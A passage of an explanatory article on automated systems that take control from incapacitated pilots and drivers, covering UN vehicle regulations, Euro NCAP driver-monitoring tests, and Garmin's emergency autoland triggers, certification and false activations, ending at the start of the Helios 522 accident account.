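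p × 0.4 × 0.94 > (1 − p) × 0.3 × 0.00999,

which is true whenever the probability of incapacity, p, is above about 0.8%. If autoland succeeds only 90% of the time, the break-even point rises to about 8%. After an unanswered challenge, p was 82% in the earlier example, so the test would be better in either case.

But this calculation uses autoland's average success rate, and a capable pilot most needs to cancel when the system is doing much worse than average. If autoland is heading for a blocked runway, a ten-second test could be fatal. The system can't reliably waive the test, because the fault that caused the mistake may also prevent it from detecting it. The best argument for an easy override, even though confused pilots will sometimes use it, is that it protects against errors about the runway, the weather and the aircraft as well as errors about the pilot.

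A lockout goes further than a test and ignores all of the person's inputs. It can be justified when another capable person controls it. Rutten and colleagues suggest that a pilot returning from rest may have to keep an incapacitated colleague from obstructing the flight controls. The returning pilot can see the colleague and reverse the decision. If a machine locks out the only pilot on board, nobody is left to correct its mistakes. Some accidents have involved automation that pilots could not easily overrule. Car regulations use milder measures, such as setting how hard a driver must steer to override the system, or withdrawing driving assistance from someone who keeps ignoring warnings.

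A time limit on the system's control works only if that control can safely end while the person still can't act. A limit suits the insulin pump because the pump can resume its programmed dose while the wearer sleeps, but it would be unsafe for autoland.

### Handing over

A capable person may also choose to leave the system in control. The pilots of a King Air that landed itself near Denver left autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). The system had taken over without being asked, but the pilots decided to let it continue once they knew what it was doing and could stop it.

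Someone who takes back control needs a stable vehicle and enough information to manage it. Auto GCAS provides the stability by levelling the wings and clearing the terrain before it hands over. Getting the information takes longer. Rutten and colleagues list what a pilot returning from rest must find out, including the aircraft's position, its fuel, any faults, the weather ahead and any new instructions from air traffic control. The pilot may still be groggy from sleep and may also have a colleague who needs urgent medical help.

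A pilot who has just regained consciousness is in a similar position. If pressing the override button disconnected everything at once, the pilot would have to steer before finding out where the aircraft was. The system could instead move down the ladder one step at a time. It would abandon the landing as soon as the pilot pressed the button, but hold height and heading, if the terrain allowed, until the pilot took the controls.

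## How cars respond to an unresponsive driver and how they are approved

Regulations restrict when carmakers can have a car warn its driver, take over and give control back, and set many of these limits in seconds and newtons. Under type approval, a government authority examines a sample vehicle and the manufacturer's documents before a model goes on sale, and its approval covers every vehicle of that type. Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, apply common rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, and accept each other's approvals.

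### The emergency stop in Regulation 79

Since 2021, UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, has included a Risk Mitigation Function that brings a car to a safe stop when the driver is unavailable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the carmakers' association OICA proposed rules for such emergency systems in February 2020, giving a driver's health problem as an example. OICA later pointed out that authorities could no longer approve existing systems under the version of the regulation then in force. By September, the carmakers and their parts suppliers had proposed the function under its present name (*UN R79*, 2020).

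A vote in June 2021 approved a function that responds to a driver who is incapacitated or unresponsive while the car is steering automatically. GlobalAutoRegs (2021) reports that 34 of the 46 parties applying the regulation were present, and that seven voted in favour, none voted against and 27 abstained. The EU had 27 member states and usually votes for all of them, so the abstentions may reflect a single decision.

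The car must warn the driver before it intervenes. When it intervenes, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. For cars that can change lanes after the driver confirms the manoeuvre, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a later rule on driver assistance, requires the emergency function to be able to change lanes on a motorway without that confirmation. The car should move to a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is possible and safe.

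Regulators have had trouble determining when an intervention begins. A car might ease off the accelerator, brake gently and then brake harder, and a tester measuring the time between warning and intervention has to know which of these actions counts as the start. France raised the issue after a case in market surveillance, in which authorities check vehicles already on sale. One French proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required each manufacturer to define a clear method for identifying when the intervention starts.

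In September 2026 the responsible working party adopted an industry alternative instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). Under the amendment, which goes to a vote in March 2027, the intervention starts with the signal that turns on the hazard lights, and the car must wait at least five seconds after the warning before generating that signal. Testers can easily observe the signal, and the five-second minimum gives a capable driver time to respond before the car takes over by mistake. Protecting an incapacitated driver requires a maximum delay, which Regulation 171 sets for cars with driver assistance.

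### Eighteen seconds under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It defines driver disengagement as the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. This is close to a definition of incapacity, but the car mainly checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where their eyes or head are pointing, so it actually detects unresponsiveness.

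If the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the car must escalate its response in this order:

1. After at most 5 seconds, it displays a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration.
2. At most 3 seconds later, it makes the request more intense.
3. At most 5 seconds after that, it instructs the driver to take over the steering immediately.
4. At most 10 seconds after step 2, it starts the "driver unavailability response", which activates the emergency stop from Regulation 79.

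The longest permitted delay is therefore 5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 650 metres. Manufacturers may have the car start at a later stage or skip stages, so it can legally respond sooner.

The sequence for a driver who lets go of the wheel is slower. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. A stronger request follows within another 10 seconds, and the emergency response within 10 more. The full sequence can therefore take 25 or 30 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels up to 1,080 metres. An unconscious driver will often let go of the wheel and stop looking at the road at about the same time, in which case the 18-second limit applies.

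The older rules in Regulation 79 were much looser. According to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), cars checked only for hands on the wheel and could wait 15 seconds before the first warning. The system switched itself off a minute after the driver let go. This gave careless drivers a reason to pay attention, but if the driver was unconscious, it left nothing steering the car.

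Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues that five seconds is still too long to wait for the first warning. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He would prefer two seconds or, failing that, the 3.5 seconds that EU rules on distraction warnings set for speeds above 50 km/h. The study is good evidence for warning distracted drivers sooner, but it doesn't show how soon a car should take over. If the first warning came after 3.5 seconds and the later stages stayed the same, the longest delay would fall to 16.5 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h would travel about 54 metres less in that time.

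The assistance system makes the remaining delay less dangerous by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from other vehicles while the warnings continue. It is not allowed to begin an ordinary manoeuvre, such as overtaking, during a warning. But according to the regulation, these systems cannot handle every situation, and for up to 18 seconds nobody may be supervising the car.

A brief look at the road can also interrupt the sequence. Each manufacturer decides how long the driver's gaze must return before the car treats the driver as engaged again, and the regulation sets a minimum of only 200 milliseconds. A confused driver whose eyes wander across the windscreen could pass a test that short.

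### Override, lockout and responsibility

A driver can override the assistance by steering, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Braking harder than the system also overrides its control of speed. The low limit on steering force allows people of ordinary strength to regain control quickly. But an unconscious driver who slumps against the wheel could also apply that much force, so a system that measured only force could register a collapse as an override.

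The regulation also includes a lockout for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. After a second unavailability response at the latest, the car must prevent the driver from switching the assistance back on until the car is next started. This is a sensible restriction on someone who keeps reading messages, but it also takes lane-keeping away from a driver who has had two seizures, along with the emergency stop if that works only while the assistance is on. The lockout doesn't prevent either driver from continuing manually, and restarting the car clears it.

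Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible throughout, because assistance systems support the driver but never replace one. This fits ordinary assisted driving well but fits the unavailability response badly, because the car is then deciding how to stop, and perhaps in which lane, for a driver it has judged unable to supervise. The regulation sets requirements for vehicles, not drivers, so national law has to determine whether someone who had a stroke without warning is liable for what happened next.

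Drivers give limited advance authorisation, because the system is off at the start of each journey and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. Manufacturers must provide free information about how the car detects disengagement and how to override the system. But according to the regulation's introduction, neither the rules nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this information. Some drivers may therefore first learn about the emergency stop when it activates.

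### Later amendments

The first revision of Regulation 171, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025, keeps the same timers and the 50-newton limit. It partly closes the loophole for brief glances. If the driver looks back at the road after a request and then looks away for at least one second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. Manufacturers must also design the system to resist tricks such as tapping the wheel to silence a hands-on request.

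The same revision lets cars withhold hands-on requests on motorways at up to 130 km/h, which makes some incapacity harder to detect. Suppose a driver loses consciousness but stays upright, with open eyes pointed at the road. Under the original rules, if the driver's hands fell from the wheel, the car would have to respond within 30 seconds. In hands-off mode, the same driver might not trigger either sequence. The original regulation requires a further check, for instance for drowsiness, on a driver who has given no input for a prolonged period, but it does not define "prolonged".

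A second revision was adopted in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It allows cars to begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. The revision also strengthens the monitoring of driver disengagement and the warnings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

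GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation. Norway also objected that the new freedoms might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, in which the driver need not supervise.

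### When the car is already driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and prompt the driver to take over when those conditions are about to end. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. ETSC's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* gives a Mercedes-Benz system as an example and notes that responsibility shifts from the driver to the automated system.

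When a car is driving itself, the driver has already handed over control, so the car has to judge whether the driver is fit to take it back. Regulation 157 presumes that the driver is unavailable unless the car has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, instead presumes that the driver is engaged until the car detects a lapse. Both choices are reasonable, because wrongly presuming that the driver is unavailable does little harm in a car that can drive itself, where it first leads to a warning, but would cause constant interruptions in an assisted car.

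Fully autonomous vehicles will avoid the problem of an incapacitated driver because they don't need a human to drive. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the World Forum adopted rules for these vehicles in June 2026, and that the rules take effect in January 2027. A passenger who collapses in a robotaxi will still need medical help.

Japan has design guidelines for systems that respond when a driver becomes incapacitated. Documents it submitted to a UN task force in February 2021, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*, describe one type of system that slows the car to a stop and another that pulls over, with a separate edition on pulling over on local roads. Pulling over demands more of the car than stopping because it must detect what is beside and behind it, and on local roads it must also deal with junctions, cyclists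 and parked vehicles. Some Japanese coaches also have an emergency button that passengers can press if they see that the driver appears incapacitated.

### Euro NCAP's criteria

Many more cars are required to warn an inattentive driver than to take over from one. All new cars sold in the EU now need a distraction warning (Shu, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, 2026). In March 2026 the World Forum adopted UN rules on distraction and drowsiness warnings, each by 35 votes to none with no abstentions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026). Neither rule requires the car to do anything more if the driver ignores the warning.

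Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, rewards manufacturers for going further. Its ratings have no legal force, but buyers can compare them. The July 2026 version of its *Driver Engagement Protocol* allows a car to classify a driver as unresponsive if the driver's gaze does not return to the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or if the driver's eyes have been closed for at least 6 seconds. The car may also use other methods that work sooner. The protocol attributes unresponsiveness to probable sudden sickness or extreme fatigue, but the car does not have to confirm either cause.

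The car must then give a distinct warning and begin its emergency function within 5 seconds. This function slows the car to a stop, or at least to below 10 km/h, while keeping it in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. A manufacturer can earn the points even if the car stops in its original lane instead of reaching the hard shoulder.

The table compares the longest delays the two sets of rules allow, counted from when the driver looks away, lets go of the wheel or closes their eyes.

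| Rule and sign | First warning | Intervention starts | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 s | 18 s | 650 m |
| Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | 5 s | 25 s | 900 m |
| Regulation 171, hands off but eyes on the road | 10 s | 30 s | 1,080 m |
| Euro NCAP, long look away | 3–4 s | 11–12 s | 400–430 m |
| Euro NCAP, eyes closed | 3 s | 11 s | 400 m |

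Euro NCAP's limits are six or seven seconds shorter than the 18 seconds in Regulation 171. This makes sense because Euro NCAP's monitoring also covers ordinary driving, when no assistance system is steering. If the driver then closes their eyes at 130 km/h, the car may leave its lane long before 11 seconds have passed. Euro NCAP therefore also awards points to cars that make their lane-keeping and automatic braking more sensitive as soon as they detect an inattentive or sleeping driver.

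Euro NCAP's protocol requires the intervention to start no later than five seconds after the warning, while the planned amendment to Regulation 79 would allow it to start no sooner than that. If both refer to the same warning and count the same step as the start of the intervention, a manufacturer has to start it at exactly five seconds. Manufacturers have more room if Euro NCAP counts an earlier step, such as switching on lane centring, as the start.

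Only 2 of the 25 points for driver monitoring depend on stopping for an unresponsive driver, and a car that only gives a warning gets neither. A manufacturer can therefore leave out the function and still score 23. The conditions for scoring any monitoring points affect far more drivers. The car must switch the monitor on at the start of every journey, and must not let the driver turn it off with a single push of a button or adjust its sensitivity. These conditions make it harder for annoyed drivers to disable the monitor.

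The emergency function ends when the driver responds, so a capable driver can easily cancel a mistaken takeover. But the protocol does not require the driver to pass a test of fitness to drive before the function ends.

### How the tests are run

The manufacturer sends Euro NCAP a dossier on its monitoring system at least two months before testing. The dossier must show that the system works for people aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, in daylight and at night, and for drivers wearing face masks. The system may fail if the driver wears dark sunglasses or a hat, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds that the system isn't working.

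Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) prescribes one test, run by a laboratory, of how a car responds to an unresponsive driver. The test driver, who wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, mask or pair of sunglasses, closes their eyes for at least 13 seconds or stares at their lap for at least 14, and continues until the emergency function has finished. The test takes place on a dry track in good visibility, and the driver may normally use simple cruise control but not lane centring. The manufacturer can propose another way of simulating an unresponsive driver, subject to Euro NCAP's approval.

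One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that responded only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. If a car fails an intervention test, a manufacturer with a good argument may get two more runs, and the car must pass both. If Euro NCAP always allowed this, the car that responds half the time would have about a 63% chance of passing overall. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the dossier, which the manufacturer writes.

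Manufacturers must also report their system's "TPR", following a separate technical bulletin. TPR normally stands for true positive rate, another name for sensitivity. Neither the protocol nor the test procedure requires them to report a false-alarm rate or limits that rate, although sensitivity means little without it.

Euro NCAP checks for false alarms itself. During a drive on public roads, the test driver notes irrelevant warnings and interventions, such as a distraction alert while they are looking at the road. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if the problem is serious. This drive will reveal a monitor that gives false warnings every few minutes, but is unlikely to reveal one that occasionally stops the car without reason. Suppose a car makes one wrong emergency stop per 10,000 hours. A ten-hour drive would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but a million such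 cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would make 30,000 wrong stops in that year.

### What approval proves

Passing the test shows that a car gives the right warnings in time and stops when someone behaves as the test prescribes. An actor pretending to be unresponsive is enough to check the timer and everything the car does afterwards.

It does not show how many sick drivers would close their eyes or look away for long enough. A driver confused by low blood sugar may watch the road, hold the wheel and still drive dangerously. According to Regulation 171, monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which includes such confusion. Short episodes may also end before the car has to intervene. The longest seizure that Nilsson and colleagues recorded in their driving simulator lasted about 12 seconds, so it could have ended within the 18-second limit even if the driver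 had looked away throughout.

Besides track tests, Regulation 171 requires authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety documents and the manufacturer to monitor its systems after sale. In principle, cars on the road could supply the cases of real illness that laboratories can't. But the regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone needs medical assistance or a device such as an airbag deploys. That excludes a car that stops safely after its driver has a heart attack, as well as one that stops for a healthy driver and causes no crash. The second revision also requires periodic reports with specified data. To measure how well the emergency stop recognises illness, those reports would have to include every activation and what had happened to the driver.

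## How emergency autoland works and how it was certified

Regulations limit how many seconds an assisted car may wait for an unresponsive driver, but emergency autoland has no common timetable. Garmin supplies the system, but aircraft makers can set many of its triggers and delays, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA).

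### What starts it

The simplest trigger is a button that anyone on board can press. Cirrus puts it on the ceiling of its Vision Jet, and Daher puts it on top of the instrument panel of its TBM 940. The Epic E1000 AX has several buttons around the cabin so that passengers can reach one easily (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*).

Erratic flight starts a slower sequence. A stability function first tries to correct steep banks and dives. According to Garmin, if it has to keep correcting for a prolonged period, the autopilot engages "level mode", which returns the aircraft to level flight. In the Vision Jet, autoland activates if level mode then stays on for one minute, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024). In the TBM 940, it activates after two minutes, according to Daher's *Pilot's Operating Handbook*. The two-minute limit applies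 even if the pilot engaged level mode deliberately, so a disoriented pilot who did so to gain time and then became absorbed in a checklist could set off autoland by accident.

A loss of cabin pressure triggers an emergency descent. By default the aircraft turns left 90 degrees and descends to 15,000 feet, after which autoland may take over.

The last trigger is a long period without pilot input. The cockpit displays a message asking whether the pilot is alert, and if the pilot doesn't press a key in response, the aircraft can begin an emergency descent, followed by autoland. Manufacturers can also have autoland activate directly after a set period without input, and can set different periods for day and night. IFATCA doesn't give a typical length for these periods. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Pilatus PC-12 PRO can activate autoland when it detects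 inactivity. The NTSB's list of triggers for the Vision Jet does not include inactivity.

US and UK authorities give different accounts of what activates autoland after an emergency descent. The FAA says the system checks whether the pilot is responsive and activates autoland if there is no input. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, says autoland activates once the aircraft reaches 15,000 feet unless someone has switched the descent mode off. The NTSB's description of the Vision Jet is closer to the UK version, and IFATCA's account is closer to the FAA's.

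This matters because a capable pilot has a good reason to leave the descent mode on. After a loss of pressure, the pilot puts on an oxygen mask, sees that the autopilot has already started the descent, and turns to the radio or a checklist. Pressing almost any control might count as a response under the FAA's description, but only one action counts under the UK description, and a busy pilot may not think of it.

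The FAA and UK authorities may be describing the same design, if the FAA's "check" is just the delay before autoland takes control, or they may be describing different aircraft or software. In December 2025, autoland activated after an emergency descent with two conscious pilots on board, which fits the UK description better.

The delay gives the pilot a chance to cancel. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, it lasts 0 to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft, when someone presses the button, and two minutes when the system activates automatically. A short delay makes sense for the button because someone has chosen to press it and needs only enough time to undo a mistake. After an automatic activation, the delay checks whether the pilot responds, so it has to give the pilot time to notice and act. But the NTSB describes a ten-second wait on the Vision Jet and makes no exception for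 automatic activations. The pilot can also cancel after autoland has taken control by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button once.

### From the first radio call to engine shutdown

Once the delay is over, autoland works through these steps:

1. It sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on controllers' screens, to the emergency code 7700. It broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last radio frequency and notifies Garmin by satellite.
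2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close, so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. At 200 knots this takes it about 2.6 kilometres.
3. It chooses an airport and broadcasts "pilot incapacitation" along with the aircraft's position, destination, runway and time to landing. It repeats its messages every five minutes on the emergency frequency and, near the airport, every 90 seconds on the local frequency.
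4. It flies to the start of the final approach, keeping at least 1,000 feet above terrain and obstacles on the way, and circles there if it has to lose height.
5. It follows satellite guidance towards the runway, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, in which the nose rises just before touchdown.
6. It brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines so that people can get out safely.

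Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), or within the range of the aircraft's remaining fuel if that is shorter. It compares runway length, wind, weather and terrain, and selects only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It gives priority to airports with a control tower but is unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too poor, Autoland selects another.

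If no suitable airport is in range, as may happen over an ocean, the aircraft continues straight ahead, or climbs to as high as 12,500 feet by default, and keeps searching for one. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

Garmin built the system largely from products it already had. Straub told The Air Current that the company saw around 2011 how it might combine its navigation, speech and autopilot technology. Flight tests began in 2014, but the first fully automatic landing came only in early 2016. Crosswinds were especially hard because pilots correct for them by intuition, which is difficult to translate into software.

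Garmin also had to design for frightened passengers. Within 15 seconds of activation, the cockpit screens begin explaining what is happening, according to *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA. Passengers can talk to controllers through a headset, but anyone in a front seat must keep their hands and feet off the controls. Garmin explains that the screens also show passengers how to restart autoland in case someone presses the disconnect button by accident. These instructions could also help if a confused pilot cancels the landing, provided a passenger realises the pilot is confused.

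### Limits that affect other people

Autoland cannot do several things that pilots do routinely, so other people have to compensate.

| What autoland cannot do | Who has to compensate |
|---|---|
| Detect and avoid other aircraft | Nearby pilots and controllers |
| Follow controllers' instructions | Controllers, who have to move everyone else |
| Abandon a landing and go around if the runway is blocked | Airport staff, who have to clear the runway in time |
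| Leave the runway after landing | Pilots waiting to use it, who may have to divert |

Many aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which can direct one aircraft to climb and another to descend. IFATCA believes that autoland can follow these commands, but the Civil Aviation Authority warns that it does not, and the FAA lists TCAS as not linked to autoland. It is safer to rely on the two regulators. If the aircraft under autoland does not follow its TCAS command, TCAS may suddenly reverse its instruction to the other pilot.

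Autoland may also land in the opposite direction to other traffic and fly through restricted areas, although it avoids prohibited ones. It has no information about people or vehicles on the runway. Newer software reads digital notices about closed airports, but some aircraft still have older versions, which might choose a closed runway.

Controllers therefore have to clear a path for the aircraft. They may have little warning, because the later broadcasts en route use the emergency frequency, which controllers in many areas are not required to monitor and sometimes cannot receive. In simulations for SOLO, a European research project on airliners flown by one pilot, one team stopped other aircraft from using the runway when the incapacitated pilot's aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and another suggested doing so at 50. At 150 knots, those distances take 10 and 20 minutes to fly.

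SOLO's advisers did not settle who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart while one of them is choosing its own route. IFATCA argues that, without international standards, controllers should not be accountable for a loss of separation caused by emergency systems that behave differently from one another. IFATCA represents controllers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but controllers can hardly be expected to direct an aircraft that cannot follow their instructions.

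Autoland's radio message states "pilot incapacitation" as a fact, although the system has only inferred it. The Civil Aviation Authority tells controllers to assume there is a medical emergency on board. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that after the December 2025 landing, the automated messages led to false early reports that the pilots had been unable to fly. "Suspected pilot incapacitation" would be more accurate and still get the runway cleared.

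These limits are easy to justify when the pilot really is unconscious, because without autoland the aircraft still would not avoid traffic or obey controllers, and nobody would know where it was going. When the pilot is capable, autoland replaces someone who could have avoided traffic, obeyed controllers and told them where the aircraft was going, and it exposes other people to extra risk for little or no benefit.

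### The certification argument

EASA requires airliners' automatic landings to be at least as safe as manual ones. The established standards require two or three sets of critical equipment, such as autopilots and radar altimeters, and airports with suitable guidance systems. Regulators' target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours.

Garmin believed that meeting all these requirements would make its system too expensive for most light aircraft, which often use small airports. It argued that autoland could be less reliable because it acts after the crew is lost, which Straub described to The Air Current as a "post-catastrophic" event. An aircraft that loses its pilots will probably crash, so even a system that sometimes fails greatly improves the passengers' chances. The FAA and EASA generally agreed, but still required extensive flight tests and an analysis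 of how the system could fail.

A rough calculation supports this argument. Airline pilots in the study by DeJohn and colleagues became incapacitated 0.45 times per million flight hours, or 450 times per billion. Suppose lone pilots had the same rate and every incapacitation would cause a crash without autoland. An autoland that failed once in 450 landings would reduce these crashes to one per billion hours, the airliner target. If private pilots became incapacitated five times as often, autoland could fail only once in 2,250 landings, which is still far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours.

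The argument depends on three premises:

- Without autoland, the aircraft would probably crash.
- Autoland prevents most of these crashes.
- Autoland lands the aircraft only when the pilots cannot.

The claim that the aircraft would otherwise crash is sound when a lone pilot collapses and nobody else on board can fly. It is much weaker when there is a second pilot. It may also be weak when a pilot passes out from lack of oxygen, because an automatic descent alone might revive them.

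Outsiders cannot easily check how often autoland prevents a crash. Autoland has completed only one landing in real operations, which is little evidence of its reliability. Straub declined to tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed, or the software's assurance level, which indicates how rigorously developers had to build and check it. The FAA did not provide details either, but said it accepts emergency systems that avert serious incidents if they perform as intended and comply with safety regulations.

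Autoland can take control even when the pilot is able to land, and the clearest evidence is a 2024 incident near Austin, Texas. On 14 September, an unknown object struck the windscreen of a Vision Jet approaching the city. The aircraft was about 1,540 feet above the ground when the cockpit displayed a warning that autoland was activating. Ten seconds later, autoland took control for about ten seconds before it was deactivated. The warning reappeared within five seconds, and autoland took control again for nine seconds. The pilot then landed normally and was not hurt.

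The NTSB preliminary report does not give a cause, and neither of the automatic triggers it lists fits well. The aircraft was already far below 15,000 feet, and the two activations were too close together for it to have spent another minute in level mode between them. The pilot attributed the activation to the impact. The autoland button is about two feet behind the top of the windscreen, so the impact may have disturbed the button or its wiring.

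Daleo counts one real-world activation, presumably leaving out the Austin activation because the pilot landed the aircraft. Autoland took control from capable pilots in both known cases, and by October 2026 it had not yet landed an aircraft for an incapacitated pilot.

The Vision Jet has had a similar problem with a different emergency function. Its whole-aircraft parachute has an associated autopilot mode. After an accident and an incident in which that mode activated in flight without being commanded, the FAA ordered owners to disable it.

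Each automatic landing with a capable pilot on board raises the reliability that autoland needs. If there were ten such landings for every one with an incapacitated pilot, the original example would have 4,950 automatic landings per billion hours instead of 450. To keep crashes to one per billion hours, autoland could then fail only once in 4,950 landings.

When the pilot is capable, autoland also has to meet a higher standard, because it replaces a safe manual landing instead of a probable crash. The rule for airliners, that an automatic landing must be at least as safe as a manual one, is the right standard in that case. For this reason, Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of normal flight, intends to meet the existing autoland standards.

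Emergency autoland can be worth having under the threshold formula even if most of its activations are wrong, as long as pilots can easily cancel them. But this doesn't justify lower standards for every part of the system. The certification argument supports accepting more cases where autoland fails to work after the pilot collapses, since the passengers are then no worse off than if they had never had it. The argument doesn't extend to unwanted activations, such as one at 1,540 feet that endangers people who were safe. The regulators may have set much stricter limits on unwanted activations, but their public statements don't show whether they did.

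### What the flight manual permits

The FAA-approved flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation" and prohibits its use in normal operations. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may also activate it. Franklin advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing.

These restrictions stop pilots from using autoland for convenience, a use that would undermine the case for certifying it. But they cannot stop the system from activating by itself, and they leave it unclear whether a capable pilot must cancel autoland once it has taken control. US rules allow the pilot in command to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the operator of the King Air in the December 2025 landing relied on that authority.

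A capable pilot who leaves autoland on needs to know when to intervene. The King Air supplement describes how the system works only in general terms and does not mention that autoland cannot go around, so a pilot watching it approach a blocked runway might wait for it to climb away. Pilots also cannot choose another radio frequency without cancelling autoland, according to a radio exchange during the December 2025 flight. Garmin designed the system to work if the pilots could do nothing, and Straub said the company was learning from that flight.

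The easiest improvement would be to list these limits in the manual and train pilots to take over in time. But that would mean acknowledging that capable pilots will sometimes supervise the system, which would weaken the argument for holding it to a lower standard.

### Systems that only descend

The Airbus and Dassault systems that respond to a loss of cabin pressure stop at the descent. IFATCA describes how they work.

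| | Garmin emergency descent | Airbus A350 | Dassault Falcon jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to lost pressure | Descends automatically | Descends if the crew does not react to an alert within 15 seconds | Descends automatically if the autopilot is on and the aircraft is above 30,000 feet |
| Turn | 90 degrees left by default | Keeps its heading, or moves about 3 nautical miles to the right of its route | 90 degrees left |
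| Target height | 15,000 feet by default | 10,000 feet, or higher if terrain requires it | 15,000 feet |
| What follows | Autoland can take over | The crew has to land | The autopilot holds 250 knots until someone disengages it |

Airbus's system first briefly prompts the crew to respond, while Dassault's acts on cabin pressure alone. Neither system can land the aircraft if the pilots do not recover.

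The different turns make these aircraft harder for controllers to predict. In Europe, pilots should turn away from their route before an emergency descent, while over the North Atlantic they should descend midway between two parallel routes. ICAO has no standards for automatic systems, so manufacturers can choose their own manoeuvres. IFATCA wants the systems to follow the same procedures as human pilots.

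Garmin may also get a direct competitor. In March 2026 the US company Skyryse announced an emergency autoland for aeroplanes and helicopters, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). As of June, the system was not certified and had no date for entering service.

### How widely it is installed

The FAA first certified Garmin's autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. More than 800 new aircraft had it by the middle of 2024. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it, including nearly 250 that owners had retrofitted, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

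In 2025 Cirrus introduced emergency autoland on piston-engine aircraft for the first time, which brought it to many more private owners. The first twin-engine jets followed in 2026, starting with the HondaJet Elite II in February and later including the Embraer Phenom 300EV. Garmin expects approval for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027.

Garmin told AIN that most of the demand is for aircraft flown by one pilot, where the certification argument is strongest. The argument weakens as the system spreads to aircraft that often have two pilots. A maker could account for this by having autoland wait longer when two pilots are on board, or activate only after both have missed a challenge.

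Even with 2,500 aircraft, correct takeovers will be rare. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would fly 500,000 hours a year and, at the airline rate, have one incapacitation about every four years. So it is unsurprising that autoland has not yet rescued an incapacitated pilot. Wrong activations could reveal problems much sooner, and Garmin is well placed to count them because the system notifies the company by satellite when it activates.

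## What the accident records show

The best evidence of what emergency autoland might prevent comes from accidents in aircraft that did not have it.

### Helios 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways left Larnaca for Prague via Athens, with 115 passengers and six crew. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (2006) by Greece's air accident investigation board (AAIASB) attributes the accident partly to the cabin pressure selector, which was set to manual. An engineer had most likely left it there after a leak test that morning. Neither pilot adjusted the pressure by hand, so a valve stayed partly open and air escaped throughout the climb. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight checks and in two later checklists, although a green light indicated it.

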